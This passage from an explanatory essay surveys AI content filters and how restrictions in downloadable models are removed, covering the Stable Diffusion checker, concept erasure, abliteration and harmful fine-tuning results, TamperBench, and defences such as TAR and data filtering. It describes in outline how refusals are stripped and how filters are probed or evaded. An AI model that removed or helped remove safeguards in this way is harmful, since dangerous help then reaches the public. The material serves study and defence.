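Content ID had nevertheless brought copyright owners more than $12 billion in advertising revenue by the end of 2024. Its errors do comparatively little harm because most claims redirect advertising revenue and leave the video up, and the money can be paid back. A provider that filters requests for help with a weapon has no such compromise, because it must either answer or refuse.

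### When almost every request is permitted

The share of a filter's blocks that are correct depends on how common the forbidden material is, as well as on the quality of the filter. Suppose an AI provider receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are forbidden, and its filter catches 95% of the forbidden requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. The filter blocks 95 forbidden requests and 9,999 permitted ones, so only 0.94% of its 10,094 blocks are correct.

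In general, let *p* be the share of requests that are forbidden, *t* the share of forbidden requests that the filter catches, and *f* its false positive rate. Then

share of blocks that are right = *pt* ÷ (*pt* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When forbidden requests are rare, the share of blocks that are correct depends far more on the false positive rate than on the catch rate. In the example, raising the catch rate from 95% to 100% would lift that share only from 0.94% to 0.99%. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.05% would reduce the wrongly blocked requests from 9,999 to about 500 and raise the share to 16%. For half of the blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block at most about one in 10,500 permitted requests.

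The library filters seemed much better, with 85% to 95% of their blocks correct, because library users looked for pornography fairly often. By the same formula, if 5% of requests were forbidden, even the filter with a 1% false positive rate would be right in 83% of its blocks. The old web filters may have been no more accurate than the filter in the example.

A second check helps, because forbidden requests are much more common among the flagged requests than among all requests. If the provider sent the 10,094 flagged requests through another filter with the same catch rate and false positive rate, and the two filters made their mistakes independently, the second would flag about 90 forbidden requests and 100 permitted ones. Nearly half of the final blocks would then be right, but five more forbidden requests would get through. In practice the mistakes won't be independent. Both filters are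 likely to flag a toxicologist's question about nerve agents, for example, so the gain will be smaller.

Whether a low share of correct blocks is acceptable depends on what the provider does with flagged requests. If it only declines to answer, a 1% false positive rate blocks one permitted request in a hundred, which some providers might accept for questions about biological weapons. If it closes the account behind every flagged request, more than 99% of the closures will be mistakes. The same arithmetic applies to the classifiers that guard language models, and it is one reason over-refusal is so hard to avoid. The calculation also assumes a fixed catch rate, but people who want to get past a filter will change their wording until the filter misses it.

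### Stable Diffusion's safety checker

Stability AI publicly released the image generator Stable Diffusion in August 2022, with weights that anyone could download. The developers had added its safety checker, a separate program, three days earlier. Anyone running the model at home could remove the checker and keep using the generator. The checker could therefore help only people who wanted it, such as a company building an app for children, and those people needed to know what it blocked.

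Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022), in *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, used the published code to work out how the checker operates. It examines only the finished picture, using CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and phrases into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, so that a picture and a phrase that describes it get similar embeddings. The checker compares the picture's embedding *a* with the stored embedding *b* of each of 17 forbidden concepts by cosine similarity, (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|), which is higher the more nearly the two embeddings point in the same direction. It blacks out the picture if the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold. If the picture is close to any of three further concepts, the checker lowers the thresholds for the 17, which makes it stricter.

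The developers had published the 17 embeddings without the phrases they represent. They told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The phrases stayed secret for only about two months after the public release, because anyone could download the file and study it. The researchers recovered 15 of the 17 exactly and came very close on the other two.

All 17 of the checker's main concepts concerned sex or nudity. It had no concept for violence or gore, and it put no limit on realistic pictures of real people. The three extra concepts described children, but they only made the checker stricter about sex, so it let through violent images of children. The checker had no documentation where an app developer relying on the words "safety filter" could have learned this.

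The checker also made mistakes when judging sexual content. Rando and colleagues asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, and the checker blocked 8 of the 15 results, none of which was explicit. When they replaced his name with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman", it blocked nothing. CLIP placed pictures of Trump close to the forbidden concept "NSFW" ("not safe for work"), which could have happened without anyone at Stability AI intending to treat politicians differently. Fifteen pictures from one prompt are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show how arbitrary a filter based on resemblance can be.

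Rando and colleagues recommended publishing what a filter covers and where it fails, as security engineers do with other software. They also argued that removing sensitive pictures from the training data would probably prevent more misuse than any filter on the output.

### Erasing a concept from the model

Retraining an image generator on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers have tried to remove unwanted concepts from models that are already trained. The survey *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models* (2024) classes this approach, concept erasure, as a form of machine unlearning. It aims to change the model's weights so that no prompt produces, say, nudity. Because the restriction is in the weights, there is no separate checker for a user to remove.

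The method depends on how these generators make pictures. A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little at each step. At step *t*, it predicts the noise to remove from the noisy picture *x*, given the prompt *c*. This prediction is written ε(*x*, *c*, *t*). The model can also predict the noise without a prompt, written ε(*x*, *t*). The difference between the two predictions is the direction in which the prompt pushes the picture.

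A well-known version called Erased Stable Diffusion makes the forbidden prompt push the other way. It keeps the original model unchanged as a reference and trains a copy until, for the forbidden concept *c*,

ε_new(*x*, *c*, *t*) ≈ ε_old(*x*, *t*) − η[ε_old(*x*, *c*, *t*) − ε_old(*x*, *t*)].

The number η sets the strength of the push. If training succeeds, a request for the erased concept moves the picture away from that concept. The original model supplies all the training targets, so the developer doesn't need to collect forbidden pictures.

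Training ties the change to particular words, but the model learned about bodies from millions of pictures with all kinds of captions, so other inputs may still lead to the same image. Casper and colleagues argue more generally that knowledge is hard to remove once a model has absorbed it. Later tests of defences inside image generators support this concern. In *SteerDiff* (2024), the best defence against attacks aimed at nudity still failed 25.36% of the time. That defence was the paper's own method, which steers the model away from unsafe images without erasing anything.

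### Grok and the editing of real photographs

Some image restrictions fail without any attempt to bypass them. Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, can edit photographs that users give it. In early 2026, reports that users could tell it to sexualise pictures of women and children caused an outcry. The users seem to have needed only an instruction, with no jailbreak.

The Independent's *Criminals using AI to create ‘frightening’ number of child sexual abuse videos* (2026) reports that in January X promised to prevent Grok from editing images of people in revealing clothes and to block users from generating similar images of real people in countries where such images are illegal. Because Grok runs on its owner's servers, the company could impose new limits on every user at once.

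The new rule is meant to prevent people from making sexual images of real people who haven't agreed to them. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject agreed, so X still had to use a proxy and chose clothing, which is visible. Such a rule could stop a swimwear shop from retouching its own catalogue while allowing a degrading edit of somebody fully dressed. The second limit also depends on where the user is, because countries have different laws on these images.

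Users first had access to the editing feature without the new limits. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, welcomed the changes but kept its investigation open to find out what had gone wrong. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said she still expected the investigation to establish the facts in full.

### Abuse imagery and modified models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds child sexual abuse material online and works to get it removed, identified 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. It put 2,230 of the 2025 videos in the most extreme category under UK law. Including still images, the total for 2025 was 8,029, as Henrys (2026) reports in *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025*.

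The rise continued in the first half of 2026, when the analysts assessed 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition of child sexual abuse material. That is 40% more than in all of 2025, according to Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). According to the same article, Report Remove, a service that blocks intimate images from appearing online, had already received 420 reports from children about images of themselves that they believed somebody had faked or manipulated, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

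These counts include only what analysts found and confirmed, so they depend partly on where the analysts looked and what the public reported. They don't measure how much material exists, and most of it may never leave private computers and closed forums. Still, a change in search effort is unlikely to explain a jump from 13 videos to 3,440 in one year. Better video generators are the more obvious explanation.

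The counts don't show which models made the images. Drawing partly on the foundation's 2024 research, Casper and colleagues write that modified open-weight diffusion models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child abuse imagery. People fine-tune these models for the purpose and share the results.

Child abuse images should in one respect be the easiest case for a filter, because no ordinary user has a legitimate reason to generate them. A provider can therefore set a very strict threshold, even if it blocks some harmless content. But a provider's filter won't stop an offender who runs a modified, unfiltered model at home. The British government has instead made it a crime to adapt a model to produce such material or to distribute a model adapted for it.

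## Can restrictions trained into a downloadable model be removed?

Anyone who has a downloadable model's weights can continue training them. Offenders do this to adapt image generators to make abuse images. Researchers have done it to remove refusals from open-weight language models of many sizes, from several developers, often with little loss of the models' other abilities. The evidence is strong for models of up to about 70 billion weights and weaker for the largest ones.

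### What refusal training changes

Refusal training uses far less data than pre-training, and a small change to the weights is enough to make a model decline certain requests. This change can leave intact what the model has learned about toxins or computer networks.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues measured knowledge and compliance separately. They tested knowledge with a multiple-choice exam on biology, chemistry and computer security, using harmless questions that stand in for what a weapon-maker would need to know. They tested compliance with openly dangerous requests, including 283 about biological weapons, and a grading program judged whether the model had helped or refused. They then abliterated Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion weights. Its score on the biology questions rose from 73% to 74%, while the share of biological weapons requests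 it complied with rose from 0% to 98%.

Researchers call refusal training shallow for this reason, and two papers from 2024 describe the shallowness more specifically. Arditi and colleagues reported in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* that refusals in the chat models they studied depend largely on one pattern in each model's internal activity. Without that pattern, the model mostly stops refusing, and abliteration builds on this finding. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* argued that safety training mainly affects the first few words of an answer.

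Like a DVD player with the key inside it, a model whose only restriction is refusal training contains the answers it declines to give.

### A few examples are enough

Qi, Zeng and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023). They removed a commercial model's refusals by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples through the developer's own service, for a few dollars. In the same month, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish reported similar work on the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which anyone could download. Using a single graphics card and less than $200, they reduced the model's refusal rate to about 1%.

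Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals, though less. Dombrowski and colleagues repeated this with newer models and found large effects. After training on 50 harmless examples, Llama 3.1 8B complied with 74% of the biological weapons requests, and after 1,000 it complied with 86%, even though the training data included polite refusals of harmful requests.

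This is probably because refusals depend on a small adjustment, which further training for any purpose can disturb. But the effect isn't universal. Qwen2.5 1.5B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 75% of the requests before training on the same 50 examples and 62% afterward.

Somebody can therefore undo a model's restrictions without meaning to. If a company fine-tunes a model to answer questions about its products and then publishes it, the published model may refuse far less than the original, and the company won't know unless it tests for refusals again.

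### The safety gap and the size of the model

The exam score and the compliance rate can be combined into one rough measure of danger. If *a* is the share of exam questions that a model gets right, and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with, Dombrowski and colleagues estimate its "effective dangerous capability" as *a* × *c*. The safety gap is the increase in that product when someone removes the safeguards. Because *a* hardly changes, the gap is approximately

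*a* × (*c* after removal − *c* before removal).

The tests covered Meta's Llama 3 models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights (1B to 405B), and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5B to 72B. The table gives some of the biology results, with the gap calculated from the rounded figures. Answer quality is a separate score that another AI model gave for answers to 100 harmless trivia questions.

| Model | Change to the weights | Exam score | Compliance | Safety gap | Answer quality |
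|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | Abliteration | 57% → 56% | 2% → 67% | 0.36 | 80% → 81% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Abliteration | 73% → 74% | 0% → 98% | 0.73 | 93% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Harmful fine-tuning | 73% → 73% | 0% → 73% | 0.53 | 93% → 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Abliteration | 82% → 82% | 18% → 99% | 0.66 | 97% → 98% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Harmful fine-tuning | 85% → 85% | 3% → 80% | 0.65 | 97% → 92% |
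| Qwen2.5 1.5B | Abliteration | 67% → 65% | 75% → 92% | 0.10 | 87% → 82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Abliteration | 75% → 74% | 43% → 99% | 0.41 | 93% → 93% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Abliteration | 84% → 84% | 21% → 98% | 0.65 | 97% → 97% |

Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens as models get larger, which is broadly right but has exceptions. After abliteration, the gap is smaller for the 70B Llama than for the 8B one because the original 70B model already complied with 18% of the requests. The capability of the altered models rises more steadily with size. After harmful fine-tuning, it is 0.33 for the 1B Llama, 0.53 for the 8B and 0.68 for the 405B.

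A small gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is safe. Qwen2.5 1.5B has a gap of only 0.10 because it already complied with most of the requests before anyone altered it. Much of the growth in the gap among larger Qwen models comes from the original versions refusing more often, which gives an attacker more refusals to remove.

With their safeguards in place, the 1B and 405B Llama models look about equally safe, with capability scores of roughly 0.01 and 0.03. After harmful fine-tuning, the larger model scores twice as high as the smaller. A developer whose pre-release tests cover only the safeguarded model will miss that difference. In 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no public evidence that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, had tested its open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

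The product *a* × *c* is a crude measure. It treats a model's accuracy on harmless exam questions as its accuracy on dangerous requests, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that it may overstate the danger if this is wrong. It also gives credit for guessing, since a model that knew nothing would still score about 25% on the four-option exam questions. A standard correction for guessing lowers the 1B Llama's exam score from 57% to about 43% and the 405B model's from 85% to 80%, so the product grows more steeply with model size.

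### TamperBench

Evidence from two families of models and a handful of alterations leaves some doubt about how general the problem is. *TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested many more combinations, using 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion weights from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Some were finished chat models and some were base models, which have had pre-training but little or no training in how to respond to users. Five were versions of a single Llama model that other researchers had modified to resist attack.

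Hossain and colleagues tampered with each model in nine ways. In two, they fine-tuned the model on harmless data, and in six, they fine-tuned it on harmful data. In the ninth, they left the weights unchanged and disturbed the model's internal activity while it ran.

Fine-tuning can fail for reasons unrelated to a model's safeguards, such as changing the weights too quickly or too slowly, and a failed attempt makes a vulnerable model look robust. Hossain and colleagues therefore ran an automatic search of 40 trials for each pair of model and attack, about 7,500 trials in total. From each search they kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. For example, a model that started at 45% had to score at least 40.5%.

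They needed the cap because searching only for harmfulness can badly damage a model's abilities. Without the cap, one form of fine-tuning made Qwen3-8B look very harmful but cut its MMLU-Pro score from 59% to 18%. A model weakened that much might agree to any request without being able to give much useful help.

The harmfulness scores come from StrongREJECT, an automatic grader that rates each answer from 0 to 1 based on whether it complies and how specific and convincing it is. An average of 0.74 could mean full help with about three-quarters of the requests or moderately good help with nearly all of them. The grader doesn't establish that an answer is correct, so a convincing answer about a weapon may still be wrong.

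Under the most effective attack on each model, all 21 models scored above 0.74 while staying within the cap. The undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights scored between 0.86 and 0.90. A kind of jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful fine-tuning with the wording of a jailbreak, was the most damaging method for 14 of the models and averaged 0.84 across all of them. Ordinary harmful fine-tuning was nearly as damaging, averaging 0.81 to 0.82.

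Harmless fine-tuning did less damage here than in Dombrowski and colleagues' study. For the ordinary chat version of Llama 3 8B, the two harmless methods averaged 0.35, against 0.85 for the malicious ones. The two teams used different data and graders, and Dombrowski and colleagues didn't limit how much ability a model could lose, so the two studies' figures aren't directly comparable. Both teams found that harmless fine-tuning can cause accidental damage, but the amount seems to depend heavily on the details.

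Every model exceeded 0.74 after tampering, but their starting scores differed, so the final scores alone don't measure the effect of tampering. Mistral-7B-Instruct already scored 0.64 beforehand, so its final score of 0.90 reflects weak original restrictions as much as tampering. Its base version scored only 0.31, apparently because it was bad at following instructions of any kind. Fine-tuning that teaches a base model to answer properly will raise its score even if there were few refusals to remove.

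Selecting the best of 40 trials also overstates the result slightly, since part of the winning trial's lead is luck, though a real attacker can also run many trials and keep the best. The cap on lost general ability is imprecise too, because Hossain and colleagues measured that ability on 560 questions. For a model that gets 45% of them right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points, nearly half the permitted loss. Neither problem is large enough to explain why all the scores are above 0.74.

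All 21 models are small by current standards, so Hossain and colleagues ran a preliminary test on two larger ones, with 30 trials per attack. Under harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for the 8B version, and the 70B version of Llama 3 scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the smaller version. Of the two larger models, they tried jailbreak-tuning only on Qwen3-32B, which scored 0.88, compared with 0.89 for the 8B version. With only two models and at most two attacks on each, this test provides much less evidence than the main study, but its results don't suggest that size protects a model.

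The benchmark's main results concern refusals, so they don't show whether an attacker could restore knowledge that the developer kept out of the training data.

### Does tampering ruin the model?

If removing the refusals also made a model much less capable, the restrictions would protect the public even though anyone could remove them, because the model's answers would be useless to someone planning a poisoning.

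This objection has some merit for fine-tuning. Harmful fine-tuning cut the answer quality of Llama 3.1 8B from 93% to 70%, but the model's multiple-choice exam score didn't change. Such an exam can miss damage that appears when a model has to write its own answers, so the MMLU-Pro cap in TamperBench may miss some of it. Hossain and colleagues report that when a model's MMLU-Pro score fell by at least 10%, its scores for mathematics, coding, conversation and following instructions usually fell by at least 10% too. That supports treating a drop in MMLU-Pro as a warning sign, but it doesn't directly show that models with stable MMLU-Pro scores kept those other abilities.

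The objection gets weaker for larger models, which matter most. The same kind of fine-tuning lowered the answer quality of the 405B Llama only from 97% to 92%. Abliteration did even less harm, changing the scores of the 8B and 70B Llamas by one point, one up and one down, and leaving that of Qwen2.5 72B unchanged. These scores come from 100 trivia questions, a light test for systems that people use to write software or plan experiments. Still, they don't support the idea that a model can't lose its refusals without losing general ability.

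There is less evidence about the largest models. Abliteration becomes less predictable at that scale and can degrade performance. It may also change behavior unrelated to refusals. Dombrowski and colleagues failed to make a good abliterated version of the 405B Llama, but their toolkit didn't support a model that large on their eight processors, so the failure doesn't show that the model is resistant to abliteration. The method also failed on the smallest Qwen, with half a billion weights, where it found no suitable pattern to remove.

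Researchers have since reported targeted removal of refusals from Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI with about a trillion weights. In July 2026 Moonshot published the weights of its successor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion. At the time, there was no public evidence on whether K3's refusals could be removed as cleanly. Results for smaller models suggest that they could be, but the figures for an 8B model can't be assumed to hold for K3.

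Few individuals have the hardware to retrain a model of that size, but a company or a state could do so and offer the altered version online.

### Removing state censorship

People who want to remove a model's restrictions aren't always trying to do harm. Chinese regulations require generative AI services to "uphold core socialist values". According to Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, developers probably comply by fine-tuning the model to give politically acceptable answers and adding a keyword filter that catches sensitive names and topics. Only the fine-tuning comes with the downloaded weights.

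In November 2026 Nous Research, an American AI company, published a retrained version of Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B. *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) describes the aim as reinforcing Western values in a Chinese-trained model. The company tested the original and retrained models with 803 prompts in seven categories, including free speech, democracy and free markets. Cybernews' *Americans re-educated Alibaba’s AI to say things China usually censors* reports that the share of answers containing propaganda fell from 22% to 1%, about the same as for the Western models Nous tested. If those percentages cover all 803 prompts, that is a drop from about 177 answers to 8.

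The retraining used about 52.8 million tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Nous called the cost insignificant compared with that of pre-training. If Alibaba had pre-trained the model on, say, 10 trillion tokens, the new material would be about 0.0005% of that. Cybernews also quotes Nous's explanation that so little was enough because the bias "is applied late, it is applied thin". Nous says the model kept its ability to carry out tasks.

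Nous produced these figures with a test it wrote itself. It has published the test, the training data and the weights, so others can check them, but it also decided what counts as propaganda. A model can score well by agreeing with Nous about free markets, which isn't the same as giving accurate answers. Nous scored factual accuracy separately, and the gain was smaller. *Китайская ИИ-модель Qwen начала ориентироваться на западные ценности после апгрейда*, a Russian-language account, reports a rise from 2.32 to 2.98 out of 5 and adds that Nous had not entirely rid the model of its old attitudes.

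Some of those attitudes may come from the training data. *Language Models Trained on State Media Sources Launder Propaganda* (Hendrix, 2026) describes studies in *Nature* which found that text scripted by China's Publicity Department appears often in widely used training data, and that commercial models had memorised some of its distinctive phrases. OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which no Chinese censor had altered, gave answers substantially more favourable to China when asked in Chinese than in English. Across 37 countries, models portrayed governments with more control over the media more favourably when questioned in the local language.

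A model absorbs this kind of bias in pre-training, along with everything else it learns. "Applied late and thin" therefore fits the refusals and stock phrases that a developer adds at the end, but probably not everything that slants a model's view of China. A test of how much Nous removed should include the questions in Chinese as well as English.

A second company, CTGT in San Francisco, has reported a related result. It trained a new model on answers from DeepSeek V4 Flash, a process called distillation. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* reports that the DeepSeek model answered that there was no evidence of detention camps for Uyghurs, while the new model answered that the evidence showed the Chinese state had held Uyghurs in "internment-type facilities". CTGT didn't alter the DeepSeek model's weights, so this wasn't tampering. The result suggests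 that distillation can transfer a model's useful skills without all of its political restrictions, though CTGT claims only that the censorship doesn't always carry over. CTGT sells distilled models, but says that the ones it ships don't use Chinese models.

Nous concludes from its work, "The values in any open model are only ever one fine-tune away." One 27B model can't establish that, although the TamperBench results make it plausible for values that a developer adds in the last stage of training. A company could use the same amount of training to add censorship to a model that had none, and a user who can remove a government's account of Tiananmen Square from a model can also remove a refusal to discuss nerve agents. If developers find a way to make refusals permanent in downloadable models, a government could require them to use that method for its own list of forbidden subjects.

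## Can a downloadable model be built so that its restrictions last?

No restriction in a downloadable model will last against unlimited effort. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious. Whether a restriction lasts therefore depends on how much work it takes to remove, which researchers often measure in fine-tuning steps. In each step, the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts its weights slightly in response.

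Developers have tried two ways of making a downloadable model's restrictions harder to remove. They can train a finished model to keep refusing even after someone tampers with it, or they can leave a dangerous subject out of the training data, so that an attacker has to teach it to the model. The second approach has done much better in tests so far, though mainly on small models and in biology.

### Training against simulated attacks

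Ordinary refusal training rewards a model for refusing harmful requests as it stands. Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), a method designed by Tamirisa and colleagues, rewards it for still refusing after somebody has attacked it. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, set out the method, which repeats three steps:

1. The developer simulates an attack by fine-tuning a copy of the model on harmful examples for several steps.
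2. The developer measures how strongly the attacked copy prefers harmful answers to refusals.
3. The developer adjusts the original model's weights so that the same attack would leave a copy more inclined to refuse.

In symbols, let θ be the model's weights and attack(θ) the weights after a simulated attack. For each dangerous request there is a refusal *y*⁺ and a harmful answer *y*⁻. TAR tries to minimise

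*L*_TAR(θ) = the average, over attacks from a set *A*, of *L*_TR(attack(θ); *y*⁺, *y*⁻).

*L*_TR is a loss, a number that training is meant to reduce. It falls as the attacked model becomes more likely to produce the refusal and less likely to produce the harmful answer. Standard refusal training would use θ where this formula has attack(θ).

A model could score well on this measure by becoming useless, so TAR adds a second loss, calculated on harmless text:

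*L*_ret(θ) = prediction error + |*h*_θ − *h*_θ₀|².

Here *h*_θ is the new model's internal activity as it processes the text, and *h*_θ₀ is the original model's. The second term penalises the new model for processing harmless text differently from the original. Training minimises *L*_TAR + λ*L*_ret, and the developer chooses λ to balance resistance and usefulness.

The method takes a lot of computation because every update requires a simulated attack. Kuo and colleagues trained their own TAR models with 750 updates and 4 to 16 attack steps per update, a total of up to 12,000 simulated steps on a model of at most 8 billion weights. The developer must also choose the set *A* in advance, and a real attacker can use a method or setting that isn't in it.

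SEAM, which Wang and colleagues proposed in 2025, tries to make harmful fine-tuning damage the model. Its method relies on gradients. The gradient of a loss is the direction of change in the weights that increases the loss fastest, and each training step moves the weights a short distance the opposite way. Let *g*_harm be the gradient for harmful answers and *g*_ret the gradient for ordinary text. When an attacker takes a step of size η to improve the harmful answers, the loss on ordinary text changes by about

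−η(*g*_harm · *g*_ret).

SEAM trains the model so that the two gradients point in opposing directions. The product in brackets is then negative and the change is positive, so each step that improves the model's harmful answers makes it worse at everything else.

Two further methods work on the model's internal activity. In circuit breaking, developers record the activity that harmful examples produce in the original model, then train the model until the same examples produce activity at right angles to what was recorded (a cosine similarity of zero). They also train it to keep its activity on harmless examples roughly the same. In latent adversarial training, developers disturb the model's internal activity in ways that bring out harmful answers, and train it to behave well anyway.

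### Attacks by outsiders

TAR did poorly in independent tests. Qi, who had led the experiment that removed a commercial model's refusals with ten examples, attacked it with other colleagues in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024). *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites that study and one by Che and colleagues as finding that TAR resisted fine-tuning poorly. TAR also made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. Kuo and colleagues write that trivial changes to the fine-tuning defeated defences of this kind.

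Designers can easily overestimate a defence if they attack it with only a few settings. Hossain and colleagues add that the designers of different defences used different attacks and measures, which made their claims hard to compare. They cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that designers often reported that their models withstood thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. When other researchers attacked, the best methods lasted only several hundred steps.

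Their own benchmark, TamperBench, was meant to remove these differences. Its 21 models included five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the chat version of Meta's 8-billion-weight model:

| Defence | What the developers did in training |
|---|---|
| ReFAT | Simulated attacks that remove the model's refusals |
| Representation Routing (circuit breaking) | Redirected the internal activity behind harmful answers |
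| CRL | Extended circuit breaking by contrasting harmful and harmless activity |
| TAR | Simulated harmful fine-tuning |
| LAT | Disturbed the model's internal activity |

Hossain and colleagues tested the weights that each defence's designers had published, so they can't have weakened a defence by rebuilding it badly. All five versions, like every other model in the benchmark, still scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after tampering. Undefended models of similar size scored 0.86 to 0.90, so none of the five defences can have lowered the worst score by more than about 0.16, which is limited protection.

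Attackers may not need to fine-tune a defended model to bypass its restrictions. Two simple attacks without fine-tuning raised success rates against such models from under 10% to between 16% and 97%, according to *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, a conference version of the work by Kuo and colleagues.

SEAM shows why this is possible. It penalises training, so it has no effect on attackers who don't train the model. All these defences leave most of the dangerous knowledge in the weights and try to block the routes to it. Kuo and colleagues propose blocking another route by including abliteration among the attacks simulated in training. This cut the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%, a modest gain for a defence designed with those attacks in mind.

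### Leaving the knowledge out

O'Brien and colleagues, from the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested the second strategy by training language models from scratch on filtered text. They wanted the models to know as little as possible about biology relevant to weapons. To measure this safely, they used WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice exam on related but harmless facts from fields such as virology and genetic engineering.

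Reading hundreds of millions of documents closely would have cost too much, so the researchers built a two-stage filter. In the first stage, a language model picked out key terms from 24,453 documents on the unwanted subjects, and a simple program then searched every training document for those terms. Documents with fewer than two of the terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.

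In the second stage, the team used ModernBERT, a small language model suited to sorting text, to assess the meaning of the documents that the word search had flagged. They trained it on 198,184 labelled documents, some about the unwanted subjects, some about ordinary biology and the rest about other topics. ModernBERT gave each flagged document a probability of being unsafe, and the team discarded those above a threshold. Because ModernBERT processed fewer than a tenth of all the documents, this stage added only 0.83% to the computation needed to train the main model.

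Each model trained first on 500 billion tokens of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens that included more scientific and instructional material. For the strongly filtered model, the researchers skipped ModernBERT and discarded every document the word search flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents in the first phase and 9.36% in the second. For the weakly filtered model, they did the same in the first phase but had ModernBERT review the flagged documents in the second. ModernBERT cleared nearly half of them, so the researchers removed 4.96% of the documents in that phase.

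Many of the discarded documents must have been harmless, since the team deliberately preferred to remove too much. Removing too much does less harm here than in a library or a chatbot, where it turns away somebody who wanted the material. A model that loses one harmless biology article can still learn from many others that cover the same ground. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of ability on subjects unrelated to the filtered ones.

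### What the filtered models withstood

The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology by fine-tuning them on text related to biological threats. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models protected by circuit breaking, with or without latent adversarial training. It was also nearly six times as much text as Nous Research needed to change the political answers of a far larger Chinese model.

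This result is the best evidence that a restriction can survive in a downloadable model, partly because O'Brien and colleagues compared the filtered models with an otherwise similar one trained on unfiltered data. The difference in knowledge is hard to attribute to anything except the filter. They also published the models, so other people can attack them.

But 10,000 steps of training, which cover 300 million tokens, don't take much computation. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six calculations per weight per token. For a model with 6.9 billion weights, that comes to about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ calculations, which one high-end AI chip can do in less than a day. Assembling 300 million tokens of useful text on the subject may well be harder than paying for the computation. This is also the longest attack the models are reported to have resisted, and an attacker with more text could train for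 longer.

The models were also small and not very capable. The researchers stopped when the unfiltered model scored 50% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing would score 25%, and didn't train any of the models to hold a conversation. A stronger model might learn the missing subject from fewer examples. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering.

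Filtering did not stop the models from using a passage about dangerous biology that a person or a search tool put in the prompt, because it had removed the facts but not the models' ability to read and reason. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking helped against this, so the two strategies work better together. But none of their defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

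Filtering may therefore restrict people most when they don't know which information they lack. An expert can find the right papers and put them in the prompt, but a novice may not recognise them. Restricting novices would still be valuable, because developers worry particularly about models that give novices abilities they couldn't otherwise get. A good search tool reduces this benefit by finding the papers for the novice, and many people now use models with such tools.

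### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025, it tested how dangerous an attacker could make the model. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) describes the test. OpenAI fine-tuned one version to be as capable as possible in biology and gave it a web browser, and trained another to solve hacking challenges. Both did worse than o3, which OpenAI runs on its own servers and had rated below its "High" danger level in both fields. In biology, the altered gpt-oss was at most slightly more capable than other open-weight models.

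The result gave OpenAI a reason to think that releasing gpt-oss would add little danger at the time. But that reason depended on the model's limited abilities, so it wouldn't apply to a more capable model whose restrictions were just as easy to remove.

Casper and colleagues draw a less encouraging lesson about filtering from the same study, which they cite as finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective on gpt-oss. This seems to conflict with *Deep Ignorance*, but the two tests differed in several ways. The larger gpt-oss model has about 17 times as many weights as the models O'Brien and colleagues trained. The biology version could also search the web, and outside information defeated the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*.

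The filters may have differed too. Casper and colleagues suspect that success depends on how a developer implements the filter. They add that developers often don't disclose how much data they removed or how much computing power they spent on filtering, which makes precise comparison difficult. So far, the evidence shows that thorough filtering can work on a small model without a search tool, and that a developer can't assume its own filter has worked until it has tested the finished model by attacking it.

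### Kimi K3.1 Pro

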